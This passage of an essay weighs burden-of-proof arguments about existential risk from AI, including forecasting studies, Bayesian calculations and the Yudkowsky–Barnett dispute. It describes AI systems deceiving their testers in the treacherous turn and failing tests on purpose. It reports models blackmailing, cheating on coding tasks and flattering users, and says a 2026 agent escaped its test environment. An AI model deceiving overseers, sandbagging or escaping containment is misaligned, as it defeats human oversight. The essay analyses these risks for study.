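An estimate of the risk can depend heavily on which past cases we count, as a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace shows. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, and we know nothing else, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If a sceptic lists 998 prophecies of doom, all false, the chance that the next one is true is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If a worried researcher lists four other human species that vanished as ours spread across the world, the chance that the less capable species vanishes next time is 5 in 6, or 83%. Both calculations are correct, but the lists are invented, and anthropologists dispute how far our ancestors were to blame for the other species' disappearance.

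A reader who can't decide might give the prophecies nine times as much weight as the species:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 83% ≈ 8.4%

She would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to reach 10%, while the sceptic needs 111. Nearly all of her 8.4% comes from the comparison she trusts less. A sceptic can reasonably object that a comparison doesn't deserve a tenth of the weight just because somebody thought of it.

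The record of failed prophecies is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prophecy of human extinction. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some of those were correct. Price describes how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the space shuttle's booster rockets, foresaw that cold weather could make the seals fail and argued for hours against launching *Challenger* in January 1986. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Someone who groups Hinton's warning with the engineers' will start with a much higher probability that it is right than someone who groups it with the prophets'. But Price acknowledges that the engineers had designed the part that worried them and were discussing a launch the next day, whereas worried AI researchers are discussing systems that don't exist yet.

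The comparison with other species also depends on whether the question is about extinction or existential risk more broadly. Most animals have not died out since people appeared, so using them as the reference class gives a lower estimate of extinction risk than using the four human species. But existential risk from AI includes permanent loss of control, and very few large animals now control their own future. Cows, for example, have survived, but humans control how they live.

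Trends in computing bear mainly on how soon capable AI will arrive. *adgeo's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes acquaintances who know statistics and respond to such trends by saying that past performance is no guarantee of future returns. The post argues that who bears the burden of proof can depend on the claim, even when the trend is the same. An investor would lose money if progress stalled, and so wants reasons to think it will continue. For someone deciding whether to prepare for dangerous AI, the worse mistake is to assume that progress will stall. This is right about how to act, but the prospect of disaster does not make the trend any more likely to continue.

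A commenter under *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* remarks that whoever gets to choose the baseline is "the sovereign". Critics object that a forecast of doom needs many things to happen. The commenter raises, without endorsing, the parallel argument that any plan for humanity's survival could also fail at many points. The commenter thinks that people who predict an AI catastrophe do have a burden of proof, though a lighter one than their critics suppose.

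Experienced forecasters don't agree on a baseline either. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people from the worried and sceptical sides still disagreed widely. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) lists differing assumptions about the burden of proof as one of the main reasons.

### Karnofsky on claims that sound too wild

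Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), made the most systematic attempt to work out how heavy the burden of proof is. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it came, he saw at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. He thought it reasonable to find this too wild to believe, as he had himself.

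Karnofsky therefore tried to turn the reaction into numbers. When a founder says her startup will be the next Google, people think of the many other founders who said the same. They start by giving her a low probability of success, and she has to explain what is different about her company. Karnofsky looked for comparisons that would set a low starting probability for his own forecast in the same way.

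Karnofsky began with the objection that had troubled him most. He claimed a 15–30% chance that this is, in one sense or another, the most important century in history. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so a century picked at random has between a 0.1% and a 0.001% chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that our century is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and the present growth rate cannot last beyond about another 80 centuries. If there is a 10% chance that our descendants will found a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 0.1% chance of being the most important. He conceded that this was still about 100 times lower than his own estimate.

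Karnofsky's next comparison was based only on how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence and how much effort they had put in. Researchers began in 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the work ever done on the problem. Success in that time is therefore less improbable than it would be after thousands of years of failure. A report he used estimated on this basis that the chance of achieving it was 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Raising the 20% to his estimate of two thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, which is not extraordinary.

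Economic history offers evidence on both sides. Growth has stayed at a few per cent a year for two centuries, while the kind of AI Karnofsky described might raise it to 100% or more. He admitted that this made him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends this trend projects that growth will explode between 2043 and 2065. Its creator advised people to read that projection loosely, because the model does not fully account for events as sudden as the industrial revolution.

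He found the complaint that enthusiasts have always said thinking machines were close to be weaker than he expected. Expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this reading, there was only one major period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is weak grounds for dismissing every later forecast.

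Karnofsky's choice of comparisons is the easiest part of his argument to challenge. He gives a 50% chance that AI takes over from humans as the main force in the world, and a 50% chance that whatever is then in charge can found a lasting galactic civilisation. Combining these with the 20% gives a 5% chance (20% × 50% × 50%) that this is the most important century in that sense, whereas counting centuries gave 0.1%. The two 50% figures are his own judgement, but most of this fiftyfold difference comes from starting with the history of AI research instead of the number of centuries. He gives reasons for preferring that starting point, but he already believed the conclusion, and his own organisation had produced the reports on research effort, growth and past hype. Fast growth and computers both make our time look special, but both came out of the industrial revolution, so a reader who counts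 them separately will overstate how special it is.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule of thumb that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't. A sceptic can answer that if people in each of 1,000 centuries followed such a rule, those in 999 of them would be right. The rule is bad only because its one mistake might be so harmful, which is a reason to investigate the claim that this is the most important century, but not to believe it. Karnofsky comes close to this when he writes that, given the stakes, people shouldn't ignore claims that lack expert consensus.

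His essay is about the arrival of transformative AI, so it supports Carlsmith's first premise but not the ones about alignment and disempowerment.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

People who confidently deny a risk also need evidence, and usually more of it than they offer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Its authors might have used the wrong theory, applied it badly or made a slip in the calculations. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

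P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "if". If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in 1,000, then the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

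A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and hospitals get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A physicist speaking in Oxford put the probability of such a disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be anywhere near that sure of not having made a mistake.

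Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk from AI at 0.01%. There is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 2%. Then

0.01% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 ≈ 0.11%

That is eleven times the original figure. Now suppose a pessimist has an argument for 95%, with a 50% chance of a flaw and the same 2% to fall back on:

95% × 0.50 + 2% × 0.50 = 48.5%

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates, lowers very high ones, and has little effect on those in between. But the two examples are harsher on the pessimist, because they assume the pessimist's argument is ten times as likely to be flawed as the other one. If both arguments had a 5% chance of a flaw, the pessimist's estimate would still be about 90%. A reader who accepts the difference has to justify it, perhaps by pointing out that the pessimist's argument depends on more disputed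 premises.

The 2% also needs justifying. It is the probability a reader would give if they set the argument aside, so justifying it raises the dispute about reference classes again.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Sceptic's estimate becomes | Pessimist's estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 47.6% |
| 2% | 0.11% | 48.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 57.5% |

The choice makes little difference to the pessimist's estimate but changes the sceptic's by a factor of about 70. Anyone defending a very low estimate therefore has to explain why AI would probably be safe even if their main argument failed.

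### Possible, likely and near certain

How much people have to prove also depends on how much they claim, and they often change the claim mid-argument. A worried writer may say that everyone will die and, when challenged, say only that nobody can rule it out. A sceptic may show that this certainty is unfounded and then argue as if the risk were zero.

To show that an AI catastrophe is possible, a worried researcher only needs a coherent account of how it could happen that is consistent with what we know. Carlsmith's six premises provide one. This claim is easy to defend because it would be true even if the risk were one in a billion. Calling the catastrophe impossible is a much stronger claim. Aijaz and colleagues quote the philosopher Bill Lycan, who holds that anyone calling something impossible when it isn't obviously so "owes us an argument". That seems right as a rule for conversation.

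Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so he is claiming that it is more than merely possible, but not that it is likely. He has to give reasons for thinking that the danger isn't remote. A critic who shows that AI will probably turn out well has not contradicted him, since he thinks so too.

Anyone who calls catastrophe likely has to show that the whole route to it is probable. If catastrophe depended on all six of Carlsmith's premises, they would need to average about 89% each to make it 50% likely, and about 99% each to make it 95% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds the system, which removes the first two premises, but the other four would still have to average almost 99% to reach 95%. They can avoid this only by showing that there are other routes to catastrophe, or that premises Carlsmith treats as doubtful are close to inevitable. They also need a very reliable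 argument. Suppose a reader would put the risk of extinction at 2% if their argument were unsound, and at 100% if it were sound. The reader would have to think the argument about 95% likely to be sound to put the overall risk at 95%.

The requirement is just as strict for someone who wants to put the risk below 0.01%. With the same 2%, even an argument that ruled out catastrophe would need to be at least 99.5% likely to be sound. A single argument will rarely be that reliable, but Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent one makes error less likely. If two arguments each had a 5% chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be only 0.25%. LeCun's reasons for having no concerns (the limits of present systems, gradual progress and ordinary safety standards) may well fail together. A breakthrough that suddenly made AI much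 more capable would undermine the first two, and might leave too little time to develop the safety standards.

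## Demands for models, peer review and testable predictions

Sceptics who place the burden of proof on worried researchers often ask for numbered premises, a mathematical model, a peer-reviewed article, or a prediction that could be proved wrong before any catastrophe happens. All of these make mistakes easier to find, but a claim can be true without them, and few people on either side of the AI dispute have met all four demands.

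### Premises and a conclusion

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether "the argument for AGI ruin" had a canonical source, preferably one with explicit premises and a conclusion. Philosophers like this format because critics can then identify a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Yudkowsky answered with lists of relevant considerations, but Chalmers saw "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them. Jonathan Erhardt, who describes the exchange in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought the two had partly talked past each other.

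Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, offered five premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. They concern AI that can reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. In shortened form, the first three describe what he expects unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination:

1. If a system of this kind understands its situation and doesn't care about human survival for its own sake, it will want to kill everyone if it gets the chance.
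2. Such systems won't care about human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first, premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

He concludes that early systems will very likely kill everyone, but his wording makes it easy to miss how probable each premise must be to support that conclusion. The fourth premise only joins the others together. If a reader gives each of the other four a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 66%, which is closer to "probably" than to "very likely". Such gaps are easier to notice in Carlsmith's version, which gives a probability for every premise.

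Bensinger warned that nobody expects ruin because of a crisp deduction. People who expect it have raised their estimates in response to many lines of evidence, which they weigh differently. Most beliefs about the future probably form this way, but a critic who refutes one line may then hear that the belief depended on the others. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives counterarguments to each argument it lists. Matthew Barnett, who thinks the risk is much lower than Yudkowsky does, described the critic's difficulty in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). He disagreed with many parts of the standard case, didn't know which parts his readers thought most important, and wanted a single text to answer.

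Erhardt wrote out the argument himself in sixteen steps. The main ones are that most possible goals are hostile to human values, that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's internal numbers) is an unreliable way to give an AI system its goals, and that developers will therefore most likely give it hostile ones. A reader without technical training can see a gap in this argument. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but a careless typist still produces readable pages because careless typing isn't random. The conclusion follows only if the goals produced by gradient descent are almost unrelated to what developers want, and showing that the method is unreliable doesn't establish that.

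Erhardt supports "unreliable" by comparing AI training to natural selection, which gave people various desires that used to help them reproduce instead of a desire to spread their genes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning in a brain. They say you can predict that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. This example favors their view, since people also break rules they were taught when they benefit from doing so. A non-expert can't settle which comparison is better, but can see from the numbered steps where the two sides disagree.

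Chalmers's request was therefore fair, and the replies were useful. The lack of one agreed version of the argument is a weak reason to think the conclusion false, because many kinds of evidence can support a conclusion well even if nobody has put them in a numbered list.

### A mathematical model

The economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk in 2023 that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of "how the world is supposed to end", and that nobody had produced one in about 20 years of discussion. With Covid-19 and climate change, he said, people can look at a model, decide whether they like it, and check it against data. He invited researchers worried about AI risk to "join the discourse of science".

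Commenters on the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* disagreed about how to respond. One pointed to Carlsmith's premises but doubted that Cowen would like them. Another thought any model would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what a future system would want. A third had built a small model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. The commenter said Cowen thought the model was cool but not actual evidence.

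That seems right, and a simpler model of the same kind shows why. Suppose people's ability to supervise AI starts at 10 units and grows by 5 units a year, while AI's ability to deceive them starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. Supervision is ahead after five years, at 35 units to 32, but behind after six, at 40 to 64. If deception grows by 30% a year instead, it takes the lead only in the eighteenth year, and if both abilities grow by the same percentage, it never does. The model makes its assumptions plain and shows which growth rates researchers need to measure. But nobody has measured them, and until someone does, the modeller can get nearly any answer by choosing the inputs. The *AI 2027* forecast had the same weakness, despite its simulation code.

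Models suit some parts of the question better than others. Researchers can fit curves to the length of tasks that AI systems complete and check them against later results, but no equation gives the chance that a government will ignore a warning. Defence ministries can't calculate the probability of a war either, so they plan with exercises and expert judgement. An economist might still reasonably want a model of the incentives that companies, regulators and AI systems would face, since Carlsmith assigns probabilities to outcomes without modelling how the actors respond to each other.

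Joining the discourse of science would normally also mean publishing in peer-reviewed journals, where other specialists examine a paper before it appears. Reviewers can improve an argument. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher thanks an anonymous reviewer for encouraging him to add a point that strengthened the case for worry. But reviewers can't check what a system will do in 2035, and an editor looking for experts on AI catastrophe would find it as hard as a non-expert does to decide who they are. Hundreds of people had read *AI 2027* before titotal criticised its code in detail. Publication in a good journal is a reason to expect fewer blunders in the reasoning, but only a slight reason to believe the conclusion.

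### A prediction that could fail

Barnett and colleagues make a more serious complaint. They founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a canonical case and object that it rests on parables and analogies. They think a theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals should yield predictions about the weaker systems people can already study, though they don't expect anyone to exhibit a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory that yields no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation could count against it until it was too late.

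Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. In their example, a coworker who brings in home-made cookies may be generous or planning to poison the office, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison leaves out that people know a lot about coworkers, including how rarely they poison each other, and that nobody selected this one from many candidates for seeming generous.

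Yudkowsky attacked this way of appealing to the record in a 2024 parable, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, published before the Mechanize essay. In it, the spokesman for an investment scheme tells people to ignore abstract theories about its hidden finances, because every investor so far has received 144% of their money back after two years. But a Ponzi scheme pays early investors with money from later ones, so the same payments would be expected if the scheme were a fraud. If a good record is equally likely whether a scheme is honest or fraudulent, it isn't evidence for either. The parable doesn't show that AI's record so far would be equally likely whether or not AI was dangerous. People are suspicious of such investment schemes because earlier ones collapsed and investigators examined their accounts, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to learn from.

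Yudkowsky has also argued that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. Critics answer that we know the beginner will lose because we have seen a great many games, and that people who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something on the way. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month.

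Even if the critics are right that the theory has no consequences anyone can check before a catastrophe, it could still be true. If worried and sceptical researchers expect the same observations until a takeover, those observations support neither side, and a reader should keep the credence they started with. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* adds that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument for expecting it still counts. These points support taking the risk seriously much better than they support near-certainty, because a reader who starts with a low probability of catastrophe needs strong evidence to reach 95%, and there is none yet if the theory can't be tested.

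Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from present systems. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of misconduct, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. They say such behavior is to be expected if training gives AI systems "alien drives", but not if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human vices, so the list supports a theory of human drives instead.

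This reply is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory can't be tested, because if the misconduct counts against alien drives, the theory does have consequences for present systems. Another commenter on the forum points out that the reply doesn't remove the danger either, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims might also be disastrous. The list is decent evidence against the view that making AI safe is easy, but weak evidence about whether the drives are alien or human, because both sides can explain every item on it.

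A more useful disagreement is about whether people can learn from their mistakes with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers have to solve alignment while AI is still too weak to resist them, and that the solution then has to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues don't expect a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They think developers would have years to find and fix problems in systems of middling power, as they did between OpenAI's language models GPT-1 and GPT-5, which differ greatly in how well they follow instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a dragon will roast its owner once fully grown, however slowly it grew. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has any data on dragons. If their own view is right,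 serious misconduct by AI systems should become rarer, or at least remain easy to correct, as the systems become more powerful, and people can check whether this happens.

### When good behaviour proves nothing

Nine years before Yudkowsky's parable, Danaher examined Nick Bostrom's version of the idea behind it. Critics of Bostrom had suggested testing an advanced AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly system, if clever enough, would behave well until people could no longer stop it, and then turn on them. He called this the treacherous turn. Passing the test is no evidence of safety if safe and dangerous systems would both pass it.

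Danaher noticed that religious philosophers known as sceptical theists reason in a similar way. A common argument against God's existence begins with suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Because the suffering seems pointless, it probably is, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that people can't tell whether it is pointless, since God would know of reasons far beyond human understanding. In both cases, someone defends a belief about a vastly superior mind by saying that people can't infer how things are from how they seem.

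Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but a consistent sceptical theist would have to wonder whether the suffering served some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar problem. Bostrom allows that an AI system might hide its abilities and fail tests on purpose. If so, a dangerous system may already exist, and Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be one.

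Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. If the suspicion is absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise because past sunrises don't guarantee another, we should drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and go on testing cautiously. If the suspicion is reasonable, Bostrom is not worried enough, because people should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already passed the threshold. Danaher says the participants need to settle how probable, rather than merely possible, a scenario must be before it deserves this much weight.

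The dilemma is sharpest if good behaviour is no evidence of safety, which is true only if a dangerous system can fake it perfectly. Suppose a safe system fails a certain test 1% of the time and a dangerous one fails 20% of the time, because its faking is imperfect. A dangerous system is then 20 times as likely as a safe one to fail, and about 0.81 times as likely to pass (0.80 ÷ 0.99). A reader who initially put the chance of danger at 10% would raise it to about 69% after a failure and lower it to about 8% after a pass. It is therefore consistent to treat misconduct as alarming and good conduct as only mildly reassuring. Treating good conduct as meaningless would not be consistent with that alarm, because if both kinds of system pass equally often, they also fail equally often.

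Researchers can also experiment on AI systems, which theologians cannot do with God. They can copy a system, run it thousands of times, stage situations in which it seems to have a chance to escape, and examine the activity inside its network. They can also train a model to have a hidden goal and estimate how often their methods work by seeing whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. The table is based on a method that raises a false alarm for 5% of safe systems and a reader whose initial credence that a system has a dangerous hidden goal is 10%.

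| Share of dangerous goals the method finds | Credence after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

Bostrom expected researchers to look inside AI systems, but he thought a clever enough system would realise this and disguise its thinking. His fear corresponds to the last row, where the method flags dangerous systems no more often than safe ones. A method that finds 80% of the goals researchers have planted might find a much smaller share of the goals that arise by accident, or none in a more capable system.

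Danaher's dilemma holds for a system clever enough to defeat every available test, but not for all AI. Developers could keep using systems whose deceptions they can catch and refuse to build ones beyond that level, which would avoid both complacency and a ban on Watson. But it is hard to know where that level is. If the ability to deceive grows gradually, the first attempts will probably be clumsy and people will see some of them. If it arrives suddenly, there may be no warning. Which of these happens depends on the disputed question of whether there is a sharp line between weak and dangerous systems.

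### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies' own agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) acted outside their authority. In one case, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. A non-expert can follow this kind of evidence without knowing the theory of gradient descent, because it consists of what people had allowed the agents to do and what the agents did. The companies' own reports carry extra weight because admitting a loss of control is against their interests, although they still choose what to include.

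Worried researchers see such incidents as early signs of the conduct they expect from more powerful systems. An agent pursued its task by means that nobody had approved, and got past barriers that its makers had expected to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares interpreted the milder misconduct of 2025 this way. Barnett and colleagues wrote before the 2026 incidents, but their comments on earlier ones suggest a sceptical reading, in which misconduct is rare compared with the enormous number of trouble-free uses of AI, it resembles human cheating, and developers can fix it once they have seen it. Barnett and colleagues also accept that the most plausible future dangers are those with precedents in existing systems, and the 2026 incidents have added to those precedents.

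The two readings conflict less once one separates the claims that the escape bears on.

| Claim | What the escape contributes |
|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes exceed their authority in harmful ways | Shows it directly |
| Companies can reliably contain the systems they test | Strong evidence against |
| People can notice such failures and respond before they become catastrophic | Some evidence for, from a system that could not take over |
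| Advanced AI will seek lasting power over people | Weak evidence for, depending on why the agent acted |
| Humanity could not regain control | Hardly any |

The agent's reasons matter because a system that breaks rules to get a better test score may stop once it has the score, while one that aims to avoid correction has a reason to keep going. A score-seeking system would still be dangerous if it were capable enough, but it wouldn't be power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, as the other system would, unless it came to use power as a way to get better scores.

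Readers of a company's report don't need to understand computing to check what instructions the agent had, whether it had any sign that its actions were forbidden, and whether outside investigators saw the full records or only a summary. They can also look for the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, because one escape in ten runs supports a very different estimate of how an agent usually behaves than one in ten million. It also helps to know whether the problem recurred after the company said it had fixed it, since Barnett and colleagues' optimism depends on fixes that last.

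The incidents weaken the sceptical argument that present systems give no empirical grounds for concern. They also count against the strongest version of the treacherous turn, because these agents did not wait until they could win. Worried researchers can answer that people see only the misconduct that agents fail to hide, and that today's agents are not yet good at hiding it. That is plausible, but if these researchers would also attribute a future decline in observed misconduct to better hiding, they need to say in advance what would count as a real improvement. A high success rate at finding goals planted in increasingly capable systems would be a reasonable candidate. Sceptics should likewise say how many repeated failures would convince them that patching isn't working.

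### The same demand for both sides

Scott Alexander uses the term "isolated demand for rigour" for a strict standard that someone applies only to claims they dislike. The standard itself may be sensible, which makes the unfairness hard to notice. To test a demand, a reader can write it down without mentioning AI, then apply it to something they already believe and to the opposite of the disputed claim.

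One demand is that nobody should worry about a danger until there is a mathematical model of it with measured inputs. Few people follow this rule when they worry about war. Applied to the opposite claim, it would also rule out confidence that AI will stay under control. The table shows the same comparisons for the other demands.

| Demand | Case for catastrophe | Case that people will keep control |
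|---|---|---|
| Explicit premises | Carlsmith and Bensinger supply them | Often only in interviews and opinion pieces, so that Swoboda and colleagues had to reconstruct them |
| A model with measured inputs | Simple models with guessed inputs | Barnett and colleagues offer none for gradual, correctable progress |
| A prediction that could fail soon | More misconduct, but with no stated rate | Lasting improvement through fixes, but with no stated rate |

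Neither case meets these demands well, so a reader who rejects one for failing them can't treat the other as established. Worried researchers also make isolated demands for rigor. Someone who wants proof that an AI system is safe before its release, but would accept no test as evidence of safety, is asking for something nobody could provide. They may still have a good argument against releasing it, based on the harm it could do, but they should make that argument openly rather than present the missing proof as evidence of danger.

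Different standards of evidence are sometimes justified, since extreme probabilities need more support than moderate ones. It is harder to justify counting the same kind of observation only when it supports one's own view. Sceptics who would have cited a year without incidents as evidence of safety have to count the incidents of 2026 as evidence of danger, and worried researchers who cite those incidents have to be willing to lower their estimates of the risk, if only slightly, after a year without any.

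## Why informed researchers go on disagreeing, and what an onlooker should conclude

Worried and sceptical researchers might go on disagreeing because they have never argued with each other for long enough. Karger and colleagues saw little movement on either side in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but they couldn't rule this explanation out, because participants had many dangers besides AI to discuss. In April and May 2023 the same institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks to argue about AI alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call this an adversarial collaboration. People who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

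### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The worried group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. The organisers found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The size of the gap between the groups therefore results from how the organisers selected them, and doesn't show how opinion is distributed among researchers in general.

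The sceptics read background material, including Karnofsky's essays, and questioned outside specialists in AI risk. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, where both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Both groups were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Neither this definition nor the tournament's definition of extinction includes permanent rule by machines.

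| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the worried group had little to do with the sceptics. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had come to expect a takeover that left people alive, which the definition of catastrophe didn't cover.

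The report came out in March 2024, and a journal article on the project later appeared in *Risk Analysis*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups still disagreed: they misunderstood each other, they had different expectations about what would happen by 2030, they had different expectations about the longer run, or they disagreed about more than AI.

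Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents had. The worried participants knew, for example, that sceptics think it very hard to kill everyone and distrust long chains of theory. The sceptics knew that worried people expect most goals to give an AI system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But most were satisfied with their opponents, and more hours of the same discussion would probably not have closed the gap of 20 percentage points.

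Adversarial collaborations in other fields do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected accounts from scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together and learned when each side's theory held. The participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments and forecasts, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle their dispute.

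### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change the view of someone in a dispute. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and everyone made quick forecasts on the 33 best. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then put the risk of catastrophe. The table gives medians for some of the more informative questions.

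| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of it | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptical: chance of it | Sceptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
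| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

Each group would learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds. The worried group would also learn something if the superforecasters changed theirs, but the median sceptic would not move if the alignment researchers stopped worrying. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that if they couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. The median person in each group would learn nothing from some much-discussed questions, such as whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year or whether the government required companies to test models before releasing them.

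The METR question did most to bring the groups together, but it explained only about 5% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%. If it did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. The gap would then be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no". Blake thought a "yes" 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues blend into 22%. The gap they should expect is

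0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or about one point less than before. (The published figure is 21.5.)

Even that one point depends on whose forecast of the METR result we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, exactly what it was before, because anyone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The question narrows the gap on average only to the extent that Blake is right to think a "no" more likely than Yael does.

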